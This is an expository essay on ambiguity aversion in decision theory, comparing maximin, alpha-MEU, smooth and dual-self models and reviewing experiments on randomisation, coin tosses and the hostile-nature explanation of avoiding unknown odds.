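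In *Are Beliefs a Matter of Taste?* (2011), Raphaël Giraud and Jean-Marc Tallon, who was a co-author of the 2008 model, also argued for including objective but imprecise information. Their title's question is a fair one to ask of Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory. If the only evidence for a set of priors is that it fits somebody's preferences, it is hard to see how the set could be mistaken. But if the model also contains the information, an observer can check whether the agent has ruled out something it had no grounds to rule out.

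### Ranges and weights

Without a record of the agent's information, the range and the attitude can offset each other. Take any act that yields utility $x$ if the ball from the second urn is red and $y$ if it is black. An agent that takes the worst case over the range from 0.3 to 0.7 thinks of the better outcome as having a probability of 0.3, whichever colour it goes with. The act's value is

$$V = 0.7\,\min(x, y) + 0.3\,\max(x, y)$$

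The earlier agent, which knows nothing about the urn, gives weight 0.7 to the worst expected utility and 0.3 to the best. Its worst case is the smaller of $x$ and $y$ and its best case is the larger, so it uses the same formula. The two agents therefore agree about every act that depends only on the colour of the ball.

There are infinitely many agents like this. Suppose an agent's range extends a distance $w$ on either side of one half, and it puts weight $\alpha$ on the worst case. A bet that yields 1 if it wins and 0 otherwise is then worth

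$$\alpha\left(\tfrac12 - w\right) + (1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac12 + w\right) = \tfrac12 - (2\alpha - 1)\,w$$

The choices depend only on the product $(2\alpha - 1)w$, so a wider range can make up for a lower weight:

| Range for the chance of red | Weight on the worst case | Value of a bet on either colour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
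| 0 to 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The agents in this table have quite different beliefs. Finding only ten red balls in the urn would astonish the first agent but not the last. Still, if an agent makes these choices by following a rule of this type, it must put a weight of at least 0.7 on the worst case, because no range can be wider than 0 to 1. Its range must also be at least as wide as 0.3 to 0.7.

Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020), in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, solve the problem for any finite number of states. Excluding sets with a single prior, and weights of exactly one half, they show that two combinations of a set of priors and a weight produce the same choices only if they share a utility function, their weights lie on the same side of one half, and one set is an expanded version of the other, by an amount that depends on the two weights. In the urn example,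 the range in the last row is 2.5 times as wide as the range in the first. They also show that two agents who make the same choices can choose differently after they learn something new and update every prior.

The set in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem may be too small to represent everything the agent considers possible, but it can also be too large. Nehring, citing Marinacci, points out that some agents who fit the maximin formula also choose as if they had a single probability for every event. It is more natural to describe these agents as having ordinary probabilistic beliefs and an unusual way of using them.

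### Attempts to separate them

One response is to define belief by a pattern in the choices themselves. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, say that an agent *unambiguously* prefers $f$ to $g$ if it still prefers $f$ after mixing both with any third act, in any proportion. If no hedge can disturb the preference, they reason, ambiguity must have nothing to do with it. They prove that the agent unambiguously prefers $f$ to $g$ exactly when $f$ has the higher expected utility under every prior in some set, and they call this set the agent's perceived ambiguity. The agent's full ranking then follows

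$$V(f) = a(f)\min_{p \in C} E_p(f) + \big(1 - a(f)\big)\max_{p \in C} E_p(f)$$

where $a(f)$ is an index of ambiguity aversion between 0 and 1, which can differ from act to act. They don't assume uncertainty aversion, so the theory also covers people who seek out ambiguity. For an agent who satisfies all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, $C$ is the same set as in their theorem and $a(f)$ is always 1.

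This method can't distinguish the agents in the table, though. They make the same choices, so they have the same unambiguous preferences, and the method assigns each of them the range from 0.3 to 0.7 and complete pessimism, which is wrong for three of the four. Ghirardato and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish an agent who perceives no ambiguity from one who perceives it and doesn't react, and that readers may prefer another name for what they call perception. Their definition is a useful convention for describing behaviour, but it doesn't independently show what the agent believes.

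Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji took another approach in 2005. In their *smooth model*, the agent has a probability distribution $\mu$ over the priors themselves, and a function $\phi$ that expresses its attitude to ambiguity:

$$V(f) = \int \phi\big(E_p(f)\big)\,d\mu(p)$$

If $\phi$ is a straight line, the agent averages the priors into one and behaves like an ordinary Bayesian. If $\phi$ is concave, the agent dislikes not knowing which prior is right, just as an agent with a concave utility function dislikes risk.

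Suppose the agent thinks the second urn is equally likely to hold 30 or 70 red balls, so its overall probability of red is one half. Let $\phi(x) = -e^{-\lambda x}/\lambda$, where a larger $\lambda$ means a stronger dislike of ambiguity. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, a bet on red is worth about as much as a known 50% chance of winning. At $\lambda = 5$ it is worth a known chance of about 41%, and at $\lambda = 20$ about 33%. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the value approaches 30%, the maximin value. The agent's belief about the urn stays the same throughout, so someone can act on the worst case without thinking it any likelier than the best.

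In the limit, the value is 0.3 even if the agent is 99% sure that the urn holds 70 red balls, because the value depends only on which priors are possible. An observer who sees only worst-case behaviour therefore can't recover the probabilities the agent assigns to those priors. The model also assumes that the agent has such probabilities, which Gilboa and Marinacci count as a disadvantage because the theory was meant for agents with too little information to form a prior. Gajdos and colleagues point out that the model separates attitude from information only if one assumes that the agent's beliefs match its information.

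A third approach is to collect a second kind of evidence. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, give the agent two rankings based on the same set of priors. The first contains only comparisons on which all the priors agree, so it leaves many pairs of acts unranked. The second describes what the agent does when it has to choose, and it follows the maximin rule. A principle of caution links the two rankings. If the agent can't say that an uncertain act is better than a constant one, it takes the constant one. In this theory the set of priors clearly represents belief, and the minimum comes from the principle of caution.

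Frick and colleagues loosen the principle so that the best case can matter too. The agent must choose $f$ over $g$ only if the worst and best expected utilities of $f$ are both at least as high as those of $g$. They prove that the two rankings determine the set of priors and the weight on the worst case, unless the set contains only one prior.

If each agent in the table is offered a choice between a bet on red from the second urn and a known 20% chance of the same prize, they all take the bet, because they value it at 0.3. The agent with the range from 0.3 to 0.7 is sure of its choice, since the bet is better even under its worst prior. The agent with the range from 0 to 1 has doubts, because the known chance is better under some of its priors. Frick and colleagues suggest that an experimenter could detect these doubts by charging a small fee for the option to change the choice later.

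Doubts about one's choice would also be evidence against the belief reading. Suppose someone takes a known 40% chance of winning instead of the bet on red. If they expect the urn to contain only 30 balls of whichever colour they back, they should be quite sure they chose correctly. If they are only cautious, they should admit the bet on red might well have been the better choice.

### Optimism and Pessimism

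Chandrasekher, Frick and colleagues (2022), in *Dual-Self Representations of Ambiguity Preferences*, move the adversary inside the agent. They keep all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms except uncertainty aversion, and prove that the remaining ones are equivalent to the formula

$$W(f) = \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \min_{p \in P} E_p(f)$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is a collection of sets of priors. Two players, called Optimism and Pessimism, compete over how the agent evaluates each act. Optimism moves first and picks a set from the collection, trying to make the act look good. Pessimism then picks a prior from that set, trying to make it look bad. If the collection has only one set, Optimism has no choice to make and the formula is Gilboa and Schmeidler's.

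Whether Optimism or Pessimism has more influence depends on how much the sets overlap. Suppose Optimism can choose between two ranges for the chance of red, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.8. For a bet on red, Optimism picks the second range and Pessimism then picks 0.4. For a bet on black, Optimism picks the first range and Pessimism picks 0.6, which leaves a 0.4 chance of black. Both bets are worth 0.4, so the agent prefers an urn with known even odds. If the ranges don't overlap, and are instead 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8, both bets are worth 0.6 and the agent prefers the unknown urn.

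Chandrasekher and colleagues wanted a theory for people who avoid ambiguity in some settings and seek it in others. In experiments with urns whose mix of colours is unknown, many people avoid betting on a colour when there are two colours but like doing so when there are many. Investors may also shun unfamiliar foreign stocks and be drawn to familiar domestic ones. Chandrasekher and colleagues prove that a single fixed weight on the worst case can't produce the investors' pattern, while their formula can.

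The belief reading becomes awkward here because, if Pessimism stands for a belief that the world is hostile, Optimism should stand for a belief that it is friendly, and the agent would have to hold both beliefs about the same urn. It is more natural to treat both players as parts of how the agent evaluates bets. But the theorem doesn't show that anyone has two selves. In the first example, the agent makes the same choices about the urn as a maximin agent with no Optimism and a range of 0.4 to 0.6.

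### Does the theory lose sight of ambiguity?

All of these theories assume that a model can reasonably include a dislike of ambiguity. Al-Najjar and Weinstein denied in 2009 that the literature had explained Ellsberg's choices as rational responses to missing information. According to Nehring, who replied to them, they complained that the literature has no adequate account of what ambiguity-averse agents believe and no convincing one of how such agents should choose as they learn. They also doubted that ambiguity was real. On that view, it is a mistake to infer from an odd pattern of choices in an experiment that people are unsure about the right prior, and ambiguity aversion would mean caution about things that "do not exist".

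Nehring agrees that the literature has not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational, but he wants to keep the idea of ambiguity, which he thinks the literature tends to obscure by focusing on ambiguity aversion. He objects that economists relax an axiom to permit Ellsberg's choices and add a dislike of ambiguity to produce them. The resulting theory can't distinguish someone responding to a lack of evidence from someone who simply prefers some kinds of gamble or is bad at using probabilities.

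Nehring's remedy is to start from the belief. The agent has a set of reasonable priors and prefers one act to another only when all of them agree. Nehring then supposes that the agent must also rank the acts on which the priors disagree, and must do so consistently, with a liking for hedges, and in a way that does not depend on how the possibilities are described. With some further technical conditions, he obtains the maximin rule, with the minimum taken over exactly the set of reasonable priors. An agent that reaches the rule this way has no adjustable degree of pessimism, so the minimum covers a wide range of priors only when the agent considers a wide range reasonable.

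Nehring does allow agents to differ in how many open questions they settle, which he measures with a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The agent prefers an uncertain bet to a known chance $c$ if $c$ is no greater than the bet's minimum chance of winning, and prefers the known chance if $c$ is at least $\gamma$ times the minimum plus $1 - \gamma$ times the maximum. If the chance of red ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 and $\gamma = 0.75$, the agent prefers the bet on red to any known chance up to 0.3, and prefers any known chance of 0.4 or more to the bet. Between 0.3 and 0.4 it has no preference. As $\gamma$ rises to 1, this gap closes and the agent becomes an ordinary maximin agent.

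This clearly answers what the minimum means, but only because Nehring assumes that the belief already exists. He admits that even the agent would usually find it hard to tell by introspection which priors it considers reasonable. He also thinks that ambiguity aversion is only "semi-rational". On his view, someone with imprecise beliefs should look for choices that are robust across the reasonable priors, even if adding an option can then change which of the others they choose.

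### Sets of priors without the minimum

Some philosophers had separated belief from choice well before this debate. Isaac Levi, writing from the 1970s onwards, represented a person's beliefs by a set of probability distributions and treated how to act on them as a separate question. If the evidence about an urn supports nothing more precise than "30% to 70% red", that range is the right thing to believe, and anyone who picks a single number claims more than the evidence shows. Gilboa and Marinacci note that most of the literature on this approach, called *imprecise probabilities*, does not discuss decisions. A set of priors can therefore make sense as a belief without a worst-case rule for decisions.

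Levi's own rule has two stages. The agent first keeps only the options that are best under at least one of its priors. If more than one remains, it may then choose among them by their worst cases. Nehring describes ambiguity-averse choice on such a view as tie-breaking.

Levi's rule can lead to different choices from the maximin rule. Suppose the agent can bet on red from the second urn, bet on black from it, or take a known 49% chance of the same prize. A maximin agent takes the known chance, since 0.49 is more than 0.3. Levi's agent rejects it at the first stage because, under every prior, either red or black has a probability of at least one half, so one of the bets is better. Without the bet on black, the known chance is the best option under any prior that puts red below 0.49. It then survives the first stage, and the agent chooses it at the second because its worst case is better than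 that of the bet on red.

The economist Truman Bewley proposed another way to act on a set of priors. His agent keeps what it already has unless a change is better under every prior. If it starts with a ticket that pays out on red, it will not swap the ticket for the known 49% chance, because some of its priors put the probability of red above 49%. If it starts with the known chance, it will not swap that for the ticket either.

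These three agents can agree completely about what might be in the urn, and none of them needs to think anybody has tampered with it. They differ in how they choose when their priors give different expected utilities, and only the first always uses the lowest.

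## Can choices reveal whether someone believes in an opponent?

If an agent can toss a coin to decide between its options, an observer can't tell from a single choice that it is planning for the worst case. A Bayesian with a single, suitably pessimistic prior could have made any choice a maximin agent makes. To learn more, the observer has to change the menu, the order of events or what the agent knows when it chooses.

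### One prior for each menu

Suppose a bookmaker offers two bets on the second urn, which holds between 30 and 70 red balls out of 100. One pays 2 units of utility if the ball is red, and the other pays 1 unit if it is black. On its own, the bet on red is worth at least 0.6 and the bet on black at least 0.3. The agent can guarantee more by rolling a die and taking the bet on red with probability 1/3 and the bet on black with probability 2/3. If the chance of red is $q$, and doesn't depend on the die, the agent's expected utility is

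$$\tfrac13 \times 2q + \tfrac23 \times (1-q) = \tfrac23$$

whatever $q$ is. No other mixture guarantees as much, so a maximin agent chooses this one.

A Bayesian who thinks the chance of red is exactly 1/3 could make the same choice. Under that prior each bet is worth 2/3, and so is any mixture of them. This is the least favourable prior for the menu, because under any other prior one of the two bets is worth more than 2/3.

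The same thing happens with any menu that has finitely many options and states, as long as the agent can mix its options freely and the prior set $C$ is closed and convex. Let $v$ be the highest expected utility that the agent can guarantee, and let $f^*$ be the option that guarantees it. According to the minimax theorem, $C$ contains a least favourable prior $p^*$ under which no option is worth more than $v$. Then:

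1. $f^*$ guarantees $v$ under every prior in $C$, so $E_{p^*}(f^*) \geq v$.
2. No option is worth more than $v$ under $p^*$, so $E_{p^*}(f^*) \leq v$.
3. $f^*$ is therefore worth exactly $v$ under $p^*$, and nothing else on the menu is worth more.

So the maximin choice is a best response to $p^*$, and an observer can attribute that prior to the agent. The prior makes the choice acceptable but doesn't explain it, because a Bayesian who thought the chance of red was 1/3 would be just as happy to bet on red outright, while the maximin agent has a reason to roll the die.

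Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, uses a theorem of Wald's to extend this point beyond the maximin rule. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, restate the argument with a lemma from game theory. With finitely many states, if an option isn't best under any prior, some mixture of the other options has a higher expected utility in every state. Most theories of ambiguity aversion forbid choosing an option when another available option is better in every state. An agent who follows one of these theories and can choose the mixture will therefore choose only options that are best under some prior.

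For example, Levi's agent and the maximin agent disagreed on a menu of three options: a bet on red from the second urn, a bet on black, and a known 49% chance of the same prize. A maximin agent without a coin takes the known chance, which isn't the best option under any prior. An agent with a coin can toss it to choose the colour and win half the time. It prefers this to the known chance, so it looks like a Bayesian who thinks the urn is evenly split. It dislikes ambiguity as much as before, but its choice no longer shows this.

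The argument depends on several conditions. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) points out that the agent must be able to randomise and commit to the result. *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty* (Saito, 2014) adds that the agent must believe that randomising removes the uncertainty. The agent must also evaluate known odds by expected utility. The argument covers one decision at a time, so an agent that makes many decisions will look like a single Bayesian only if it treats them all as one plan.

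### Changing the menu

If the bookmaker swaps the stakes, so that black pays 2 and red pays 1, the maximin agent bets on black with probability 1/3. The observer must now attribute to it a prior that the urn is two-thirds red. A Bayesian who thought the urn was one-third red would bet on black, for an expected payoff of 4/3. Choices from two menus are therefore enough to show that the agent has no fixed prior about the urn.

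Greinecker and Kuzmics give an example from finance. An asset will be worth either 1 or −1, and a risk-neutral trader can buy or sell up to one unit at a stated price. Suppose the trader thinks the probability of the higher value is between 1/4 and 3/4, so that the expected value is between −0.5 and 0.5. At a price of 0.2, buying a unit could mean an expected loss of 0.7 and selling one an expected loss of 0.3, so a maximin trader stays out. A Bayesian would be content to stay out only if the expected value were exactly 0.2, which requires a probability of 0.6. At a price of −0.2 the maximin trader also stays out, but a Bayesian would need a probability of 0.4 to be content to do the same.

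A trader who believes an opponent can see whether they are buying or selling, and then adjust the asset's value, would also stay out of the market. So would a trader who thinks the market price is an accurate estimate of the value, which is a common belief that doesn't involve malice. Changing the menu can rule out a fixed prior, but it can't show whether the agent thinks the facts depend on the menu, or why.

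### Who moves first, nature or the coin?

Raiffa replied to Ellsberg in 1961 that a bettor could let a coin pick the colour, say red for heads and black for tails. The coin has a 50% chance of matching the ball whatever its colour, so Raiffa saw no reason to prefer the first urn.

Saito finds three problems with this argument. First, as Ellsberg noted, his subjects could not freely choose both an urn and a colour, so the coin was no use to them. Second, Raiffa assumes that the agent will abide by the result of the toss. Third, he assumes that the toss removes the uncertainty, but whether it does depends on how the agent thinks about it. The agent can start with the ball, as Raiffa did, or with the coin. If it starts with the coin, it sees that heads leaves it with a bet on red and tails with a bet on black, each worth 0.3.

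If $p$ is the chance of red, the two calculations are

$$\min_p\left[\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12(1-p)\right] = 0.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac12\min_p p + \tfrac12\min_p(1-p) = 0.3$$

In the first case, nature picks one $p$ that applies to both results of the toss. In the second, nature picks $p$ after seeing the coin, so it can make red rare after heads and black rare after tails. An agent should value the coin-toss bet at 0.5 if it thinks somebody filled the urn before the toss, and at 0.3 if it thinks somebody will fill it after seeing the coin land.

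Saito's model also allows for agents in between, who give weight $\delta$ to the first calculation and $1-\delta$ to the second, so the coin-toss bet is worth $0.5\delta + 0.3(1-\delta)$ to them. Saito interprets $\delta$ as the agent's belief that randomising removes the uncertainty. People can toss a coin in their heads, and an observer may not see them do it, so Saito looks at how much they value being able to choose the colour. When the experimenter names the colour, the agent has nothing to randomise over and values the bet at 0.3. When the agent can pick the colour, it values the bet at 0.4 if $\delta = 0.5$, and the difference reveals $\delta$. But a suspicious person would also like to pick the colour, because the experimenter might name the rarer one.

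Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, have nature move twice. Before the agent acts, nature picks a *scenario*, which is a set of priors, and afterwards it picks one prior from that set. Three ways of filling the second urn illustrate how this works:

| Before the toss, someone puts in | After the toss, they add | Worst-case value of the coin-toss bet |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 balls | Nothing | 0.5 |
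| 30 balls of one colour and 50 of the other | 20 balls of any colour | 0.4 |
| 30 balls of each colour | 40 balls of any colour | 0.3 |

In the middle row, suppose the urn already contains 30 red and 50 black balls. After heads, the chance of red can be as low as 0.3, but after tails the chance of black can't fall below 0.5, so the average is 0.4. A bet on a colour the agent names in advance is worth 0.3 in all three cases, so the cases differ only when the agent uses the coin to choose the colour.

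Someone who finds the coin useless does not necessarily believe in an opponent who moves late, because a person who believes in no opponent can make either calculation. If they start with the ball, the coin has removed the ambiguity, leaving nothing to dislike. If they start with the coin, they see that they will hold an ambiguous bet whichever way it lands, and they may dislike that. Saito considers both ways of thinking legitimate.

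Believing in an opponent who moved early also doesn't explain why an agent would still prefer the first urn when it can choose a colour in secret. An opponent who has to fill the urn without knowing which colour the agent will back, and who expects the agent to play well, can do no better than an even split. The agent should then consider red and black equally likely, and it can bet on either colour without needing a coin.

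A more informative test is whether the agent's valuation changes with when the urn is filled. Someone who believes in a reactive opponent should find the coin useful if the urn was sealed before the toss, but useless if the person filling it can see how the coin landed. Someone who only dislikes unknown odds has less reason to care about the timing. Even this test is imperfect, because the order of events might affect which calculation the agent thinks to make.

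If both colours are equally good, an opponent who sees the coin can't make tossing it worse than naming a colour. So when people would pay to avoid the toss, they must have some other reason. In *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, Akita and Nakamura (2025) suggest that the toss forces the agent, who partly chooses how to see the situation, to think about more unknown events at once. Their example is a toss to decide between a bet on the temperature in Athens and one on the temperature in Beijing, where the agent knows little about either city.

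The agent with an Optimism and a Pessimism, from Chandrasekher and colleagues' theory, is a special case because it dislikes the coin toss for interfering with its wishful thinking, not out of fear of an opponent. In the earlier example with ranges of 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.8, a bet on either colour was worth 0.4 because Optimism picked the range that suited that bet. If Optimism has to pick before the coin lands, the range will suit only one of the two results, and the coin-toss bet is worth $\tfrac12 \times 0.4 + \tfrac12 \times 0.2 = 0.3$.

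### What people do with the coin

*Attitudes towards Uncertainty and Randomization* (Dominiak and Schnedler, 2009) reports a 2008 experiment at the University of Mannheim that measured how much people valued Raiffa's coin. One urn held ten white and ten yellow balls, and another held twenty balls in a mixture that the subjects didn't know. Subjects chose between sure payments and tickets that paid out on one colour, and the payment at which they gave up a ticket showed how much they valued it. A "chameleon ticket" became a yellow ticket for the unknown urn if a coin landed heads and a white one if it landed tails. To avoid suspicion, the experimenters kept both urns in view and used a subject's coin.

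Of the 88 subjects whose answers were usable, 48 were averse to the unknown urn, and 35 of those valued its two colours equally. If those 35 had reasoned as Raiffa did, they should all have liked the chameleon ticket best. Only 6 did, while 17 valued it the same as a ticket for one colour and 12 valued it less.

The 17 behaved as if nature could respond to the coin, but the urn was on a table in front of them, so it seems more likely that they just started with the coin. An opponent of this kind cannot explain the choices of the 12. But the experiment was not very sensitive. A winning ticket paid only 10 cents, and the method measured values in steps of half a cent, so some of the 17 may have had a preference too slight to detect. The experimenters also paid for every choice, so subjects could hedge in another way, by holding tickets for both colours.

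Most experiments on ambiguity ask several questions and pay for one of them, chosen at random. In *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022) tested whether this random choice works like Raiffa's coin and so hides ambiguity aversion. They used two bags with two poker chips each. The known bag held one red and one blue chip, and the unknown bag could hold any combination. A winning bet paid €10 from the known bag and €10.20 from the unknown one, so anyone who chose the known bag accepted a smaller prize to avoid ambiguity.

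A control group of 84 people picked a colour and then a bag, and 50% picked the known bag. Other groups chose a bag for each colour, knowing that only one of the two choices would count. Choosing the unknown bag both times gives a 50% chance of €10.20 whatever the bag contains, which is better than the known bag's 50% chance of €10. In one group of 87, a die roll determined which choice counted after a participant had drawn the chips, and only 25.3% chose the known bag for both colours. In another group of 87, each subject drew a sealed envelope that determined which choice would count before they chose, and 28.7% chose the known bag for both colours.

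Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects considered each choice separately, while the other half chose as if they had noticed the hedge, though they admit that some may have been following a simpler rule of thumb. They had expected more ambiguity aversion with the envelopes than with the die, because people who know that their question is already in an envelope might think about each question on its own. The difference was too small to be significant. Since someone had filled the bags before the subjects arrived, this result fits equally well whether or not subjects believed in an opponent who moved early.

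A follow-up with 215 people varied when the experimenter filled the unknown bag. Subjects sealed their choices in envelopes, so the experimenter couldn't respond to them, but an imaginary nature still could. If people had been randomising in their heads, they should have liked the unknown bag less when the experimenter filled it after they chose. Baillon and colleagues found no sign of that.

In two of the groups, the experimenters also filled the bag after the random selection. The share of subjects who chose the known bag was about 11 percentage points lower in these groups than in the groups with a single question. If the subjects had imagined a nature that could respond to the selection, the shares should have been equal, because the hedge would have been worthless to them. The difference is weak evidence ($p = 0.093$) against a general belief in an opponent who moves late, and the pandemic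 forced the experimenters to stop before they had as many subjects as planned. By their rough estimate, 15% to 25% of the ambiguity-averse subjects behaved as Saito's and Ke and Zhang's models would suggest. They also report that an earlier experiment by Jörg Oechssler, Hannes Rau and Alex Roomets found no effect from changing the order of the hedge and the draw.

Kuzmics and colleagues let all subjects bet on white, from an urn with 49 white balls out of 100, or on green or yellow, from an urn with those two colours in an unknown proportion. Some subjects could also have a third party toss a coin to choose between green and yellow after the experimenters had drawn the balls. This removes any need for self-control and gives even an opponent who moves late no chance to respond. Some groups also watched two short videos. One explained that the coin wins half the time whatever ball comes out,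 and the other that no one can say what the chance of winning is once the coin has landed.

| | Chose white, without the coin option | Chose white, with the coin option |
|---|---|---|
| No videos | 45% (26 of 58) | 37% (20 of 54) |
| Both videos | 58% (35 of 60) | 23% (13 of 56) |

After both videos, the gap between the two versions was large ($p < 0.001$), although Kuzmics and colleagues decided to test for it only after seeing the data. They estimate that up to 35% of people avoid ambiguity but will accept a coin toss if somebody else tosses the coin. The 23% who still bet on white don't fit any of the usual theories, nor do they fit a belief in an opponent, unless they thought someone would cheat after the balls were out.

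Kuzmics and colleagues mention one reason why people might need somebody else to toss the coin. A maximin agent that tosses its own coin and gets heads now has a bet on red, which it values at 0.3, so it will want to toss again. The same will happen after every toss, and the agent may end up taking the known 49% chance instead. A person who believes that an opponent filled the urn before the toss can accept the first result, because they think red is as likely as black.

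### Abandoned plans and unwanted information

The urge to toss again is an example of *dynamic inconsistency*, in which an agent makes a plan and then doesn't want to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. The maximin trader has this problem too. If it knew the price, it would buy below −0.5, sell above 0.5 and otherwise stay out. But suppose it has to send instructions before knowing the price, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1 and carries no information about the asset's value. Whatever the asset is worth, instructions to trade as it would if it knew the price earn 0.375 on average, while instructions to buy at any price below 0 and sell at any price above 0 earn 0.5, so the maximin trader sends the second set.

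If the price is then 0.2, the plan is to sell. Selling at that price could mean an expected loss of 0.3, so the trader will cancel the order if it can. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove, for a much more general market, that any instructions an ambiguity-averse trader would send in advance could also come from a Bayesian with the same attitude to risk. Whether the trader looks Bayesian therefore depends on whether it has to commit before knowing the price.

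A maximin agent may also refuse free information. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin, hides the result, and gives the agent a ticket that wins if the coin landed heads and the ball from the second urn is red, or if it landed tails and the ball is black. Whatever the ball's colour, the ticket has a 50% chance of winning, so the agent would rather keep it than swap it for a known 45% chance of the same prize. The friend now offers to show it the coin. If the agent sees heads, the ticket becomes a bet on red, and if it sees tails, a bet on black. It values either bet at 0.3, so it will swap in both cases and end up with a 45% chance. It would therefore rather not look, and would even give up a little of its chance of winning to avoid looking.

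A Bayesian would never pay to avoid free information, because they could always ignore it. An ambiguity-averse agent might, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein counted this against theories of ambiguity aversion. The agent could avoid the problem by choosing a complete plan in advance and sticking to it, and infra-Bayesian theory has an update rule meant to keep the agent to such a plan.

Emre Ozdenoren and James Peck argue in *Ambiguity Aversion, Games against Nature, and Dynamic Consistency* (2008) that such behaviour can be ordinary play in a game against a malevolent nature. Sensible play depends on the rules of the game, especially on when nature moves. We can apply this to the ticket by considering three opponents.

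Neither of these opponents would make the agent refuse to look at the coin. The first opponent fills the urn before the friend tosses the coin, and an even split is again the best it can do. When the agent sees heads, it still thinks red has a 50% chance, so it keeps the ticket, and looking does no harm. The second opponent sees the coin before filling the urn, so the ticket is worth only 0.3 from the start. The agent swaps it immediately and has no use for the information.

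The third opponent fills the urn last, but sees the coin only if the agent looks at it. If the agent doesn't look, the opponent has to fill the urn without knowing which colour wins, and the ticket is worth 0.5. If the agent looks, the opponent also learns the winning colour, and the ticket is worth only 0.45. It is therefore sensible for the agent to refuse to look, just as a card player might decline to turn over a card that everyone else at the table would see too.

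The belief reading can therefore explain why an agent refuses free information only if the agent believes in an opponent who learns whatever the agent learns and can still act on it. That belief is reasonable about some rivals but strange about a sealed urn, so an agent that refused to look at the coin in private after the urn was sealed would probably have some other reason.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by controlling who sees the coin before the urn is filled. If only the person who fills the urn sees it, an agent that believes this person is hostile should swap the ticket, while one that just dislikes ambiguity could keep it. If only the agent sees the coin, an agent that believes the person is hostile can keep the ticket, since that person doesn't know which colour wins, but one that dislikes ambiguity will want to swap.

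### Behaviourists and mentalists

Whether experiments like these can reveal a belief depends partly on what a belief is. For a *behaviourist*, having a belief just means making choices that the belief can represent. For a *mentalist*, a belief is a separate state of mind that helps cause choices, and two people can make the same choices while believing different things.

If a behaviourist saw only one menu, they could say that a maximin agent with a die believes the second urn is one-third red, because that prior represents its choice. After the bookmaker swaps the stakes, they need a more complicated explanation. Either a belief in an opponent who responds to the agent's choice or a set of priors combined with the maximin rule will do. As long as both fit everything the agent would choose, a behaviourist has no grounds for asking which is really in the agent's mind. But if the agent would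 keep the ticket when only the person filling the urn sees the coin, the belief in a hostile opponent no longer fits, and the behaviourist can reject it.

A mentalist would treat all of these choices as evidence, but not as conclusive. Suppose a company requires its buyers to list the worst case for every supplier on a worksheet and pick the supplier whose worst case is best. If two buyers always follow the worksheet, their choices won't reveal that only one of them is convinced that suppliers will always do their worst. A mentalist could still ask them what they expect, or see which of them is surprised when a delivery arrives on time.

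Kuzmics and colleagues' videos pose a difficulty for the behaviourist. They changed many people's choices without changing the payoffs, so Kuzmics and colleagues infer that many subjects had not fully understood the problem at first. In the version without the coin option, 17% of those who watched the videos said their preferences had become less clear, compared with 3% in the version with it. A mentalist can say that some of these people were confused, or had no settled view of the urn for their choices to reveal. A behaviourist has to decide whether the choices people make before or after the explanation show what they believe. If the behaviourist uses the choices people make once they understand the problem, deciding when they understand it requires a judgement about their minds.

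## Do people who avoid unknown odds think the odds are set against them?

The experiments with coins and envelopes gave little sign that most people imagine an opponent who reacts to their choices. People may still have a simpler suspicion, that somebody has arranged the unknown option to be a bad deal. Psychologists call this the *hostile nature* hypothesis. As PCI RR's *Reducing ambiguity in the psychological understanding of ambiguity avoidance* (2022) defines it, people expect the more ambiguous option to be biased against them. (PCI RR, or Peer Community in Registered Reports, reviews plans for studies before anyone collects the data.)

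The belief reading, taken as a claim about human minds, is that people avoid unknown odds because they think the odds are set against them. Experimenters can test this by giving people more or less reason to be suspicious and seeing whether their choices change. Asking people whether they are suspicious is a weaker test, because someone can suspect the experimenter and still avoid an urn with unknown odds for another reason.

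### Six explanations

In *Psychological sources of ambiguity avoidance*, Curley, Yates and Abrams (1986) ran five experiments on six possible explanations for why people avoid unknown odds. One was hostile nature, the idea that people think the odds are set against them. People might also worry about how others will judge their decision, or how they will judge it themselves later. They might dislike all uncertainty, including known risks. They might choose the known odds only to break a tie between options that otherwise seem equally good. Or they might not be avoiding ambiguity deliberately at all.

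Sze Ying Yiu and Gilad Feldman, who later planned a replication, describe in PCI RR's *Reply to decision letter reviews* how Curley and colleagues tested hostile nature. Subjects had to imagine filling the ambiguous bag themselves and consider whether they could bias the lottery against a player "no matter what color the player selects". They couldn't, because a mix that is bad for one colour is good for the other. Anyone who avoided the bag out of suspicion should have found it less worrying once they realised this, but Curley and colleagues found no support for hostile nature. The exercise wouldn't reassure someone with a vaguer fear, for example that the experimenter might cheat during the draw.

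Of the six explanations, only concern about other people's judgement affected choices. Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum (2021), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty*, report that subjects avoided ambiguity more when others were watching. Losing a bet may look foolish, rather than just unlucky, if the person chose unknown odds over known ones. Curley and colleagues concluded that this concern was the most promising direction for research.

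Fox and colleagues note that Stefan Trautmann, Ferdinand Vieider and Peter Wakker replicated the effect in 2008. They gave 41 students a hypothetical choice between a known even chance of €15 and an unknown chance of €16. Of the 19 students who had to leave their name and email address, in case an economist wanted them to explain their choice, 15 chose the known odds, compared with 11 of the 22 anonymous students.

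### A replication that found support for suspicion

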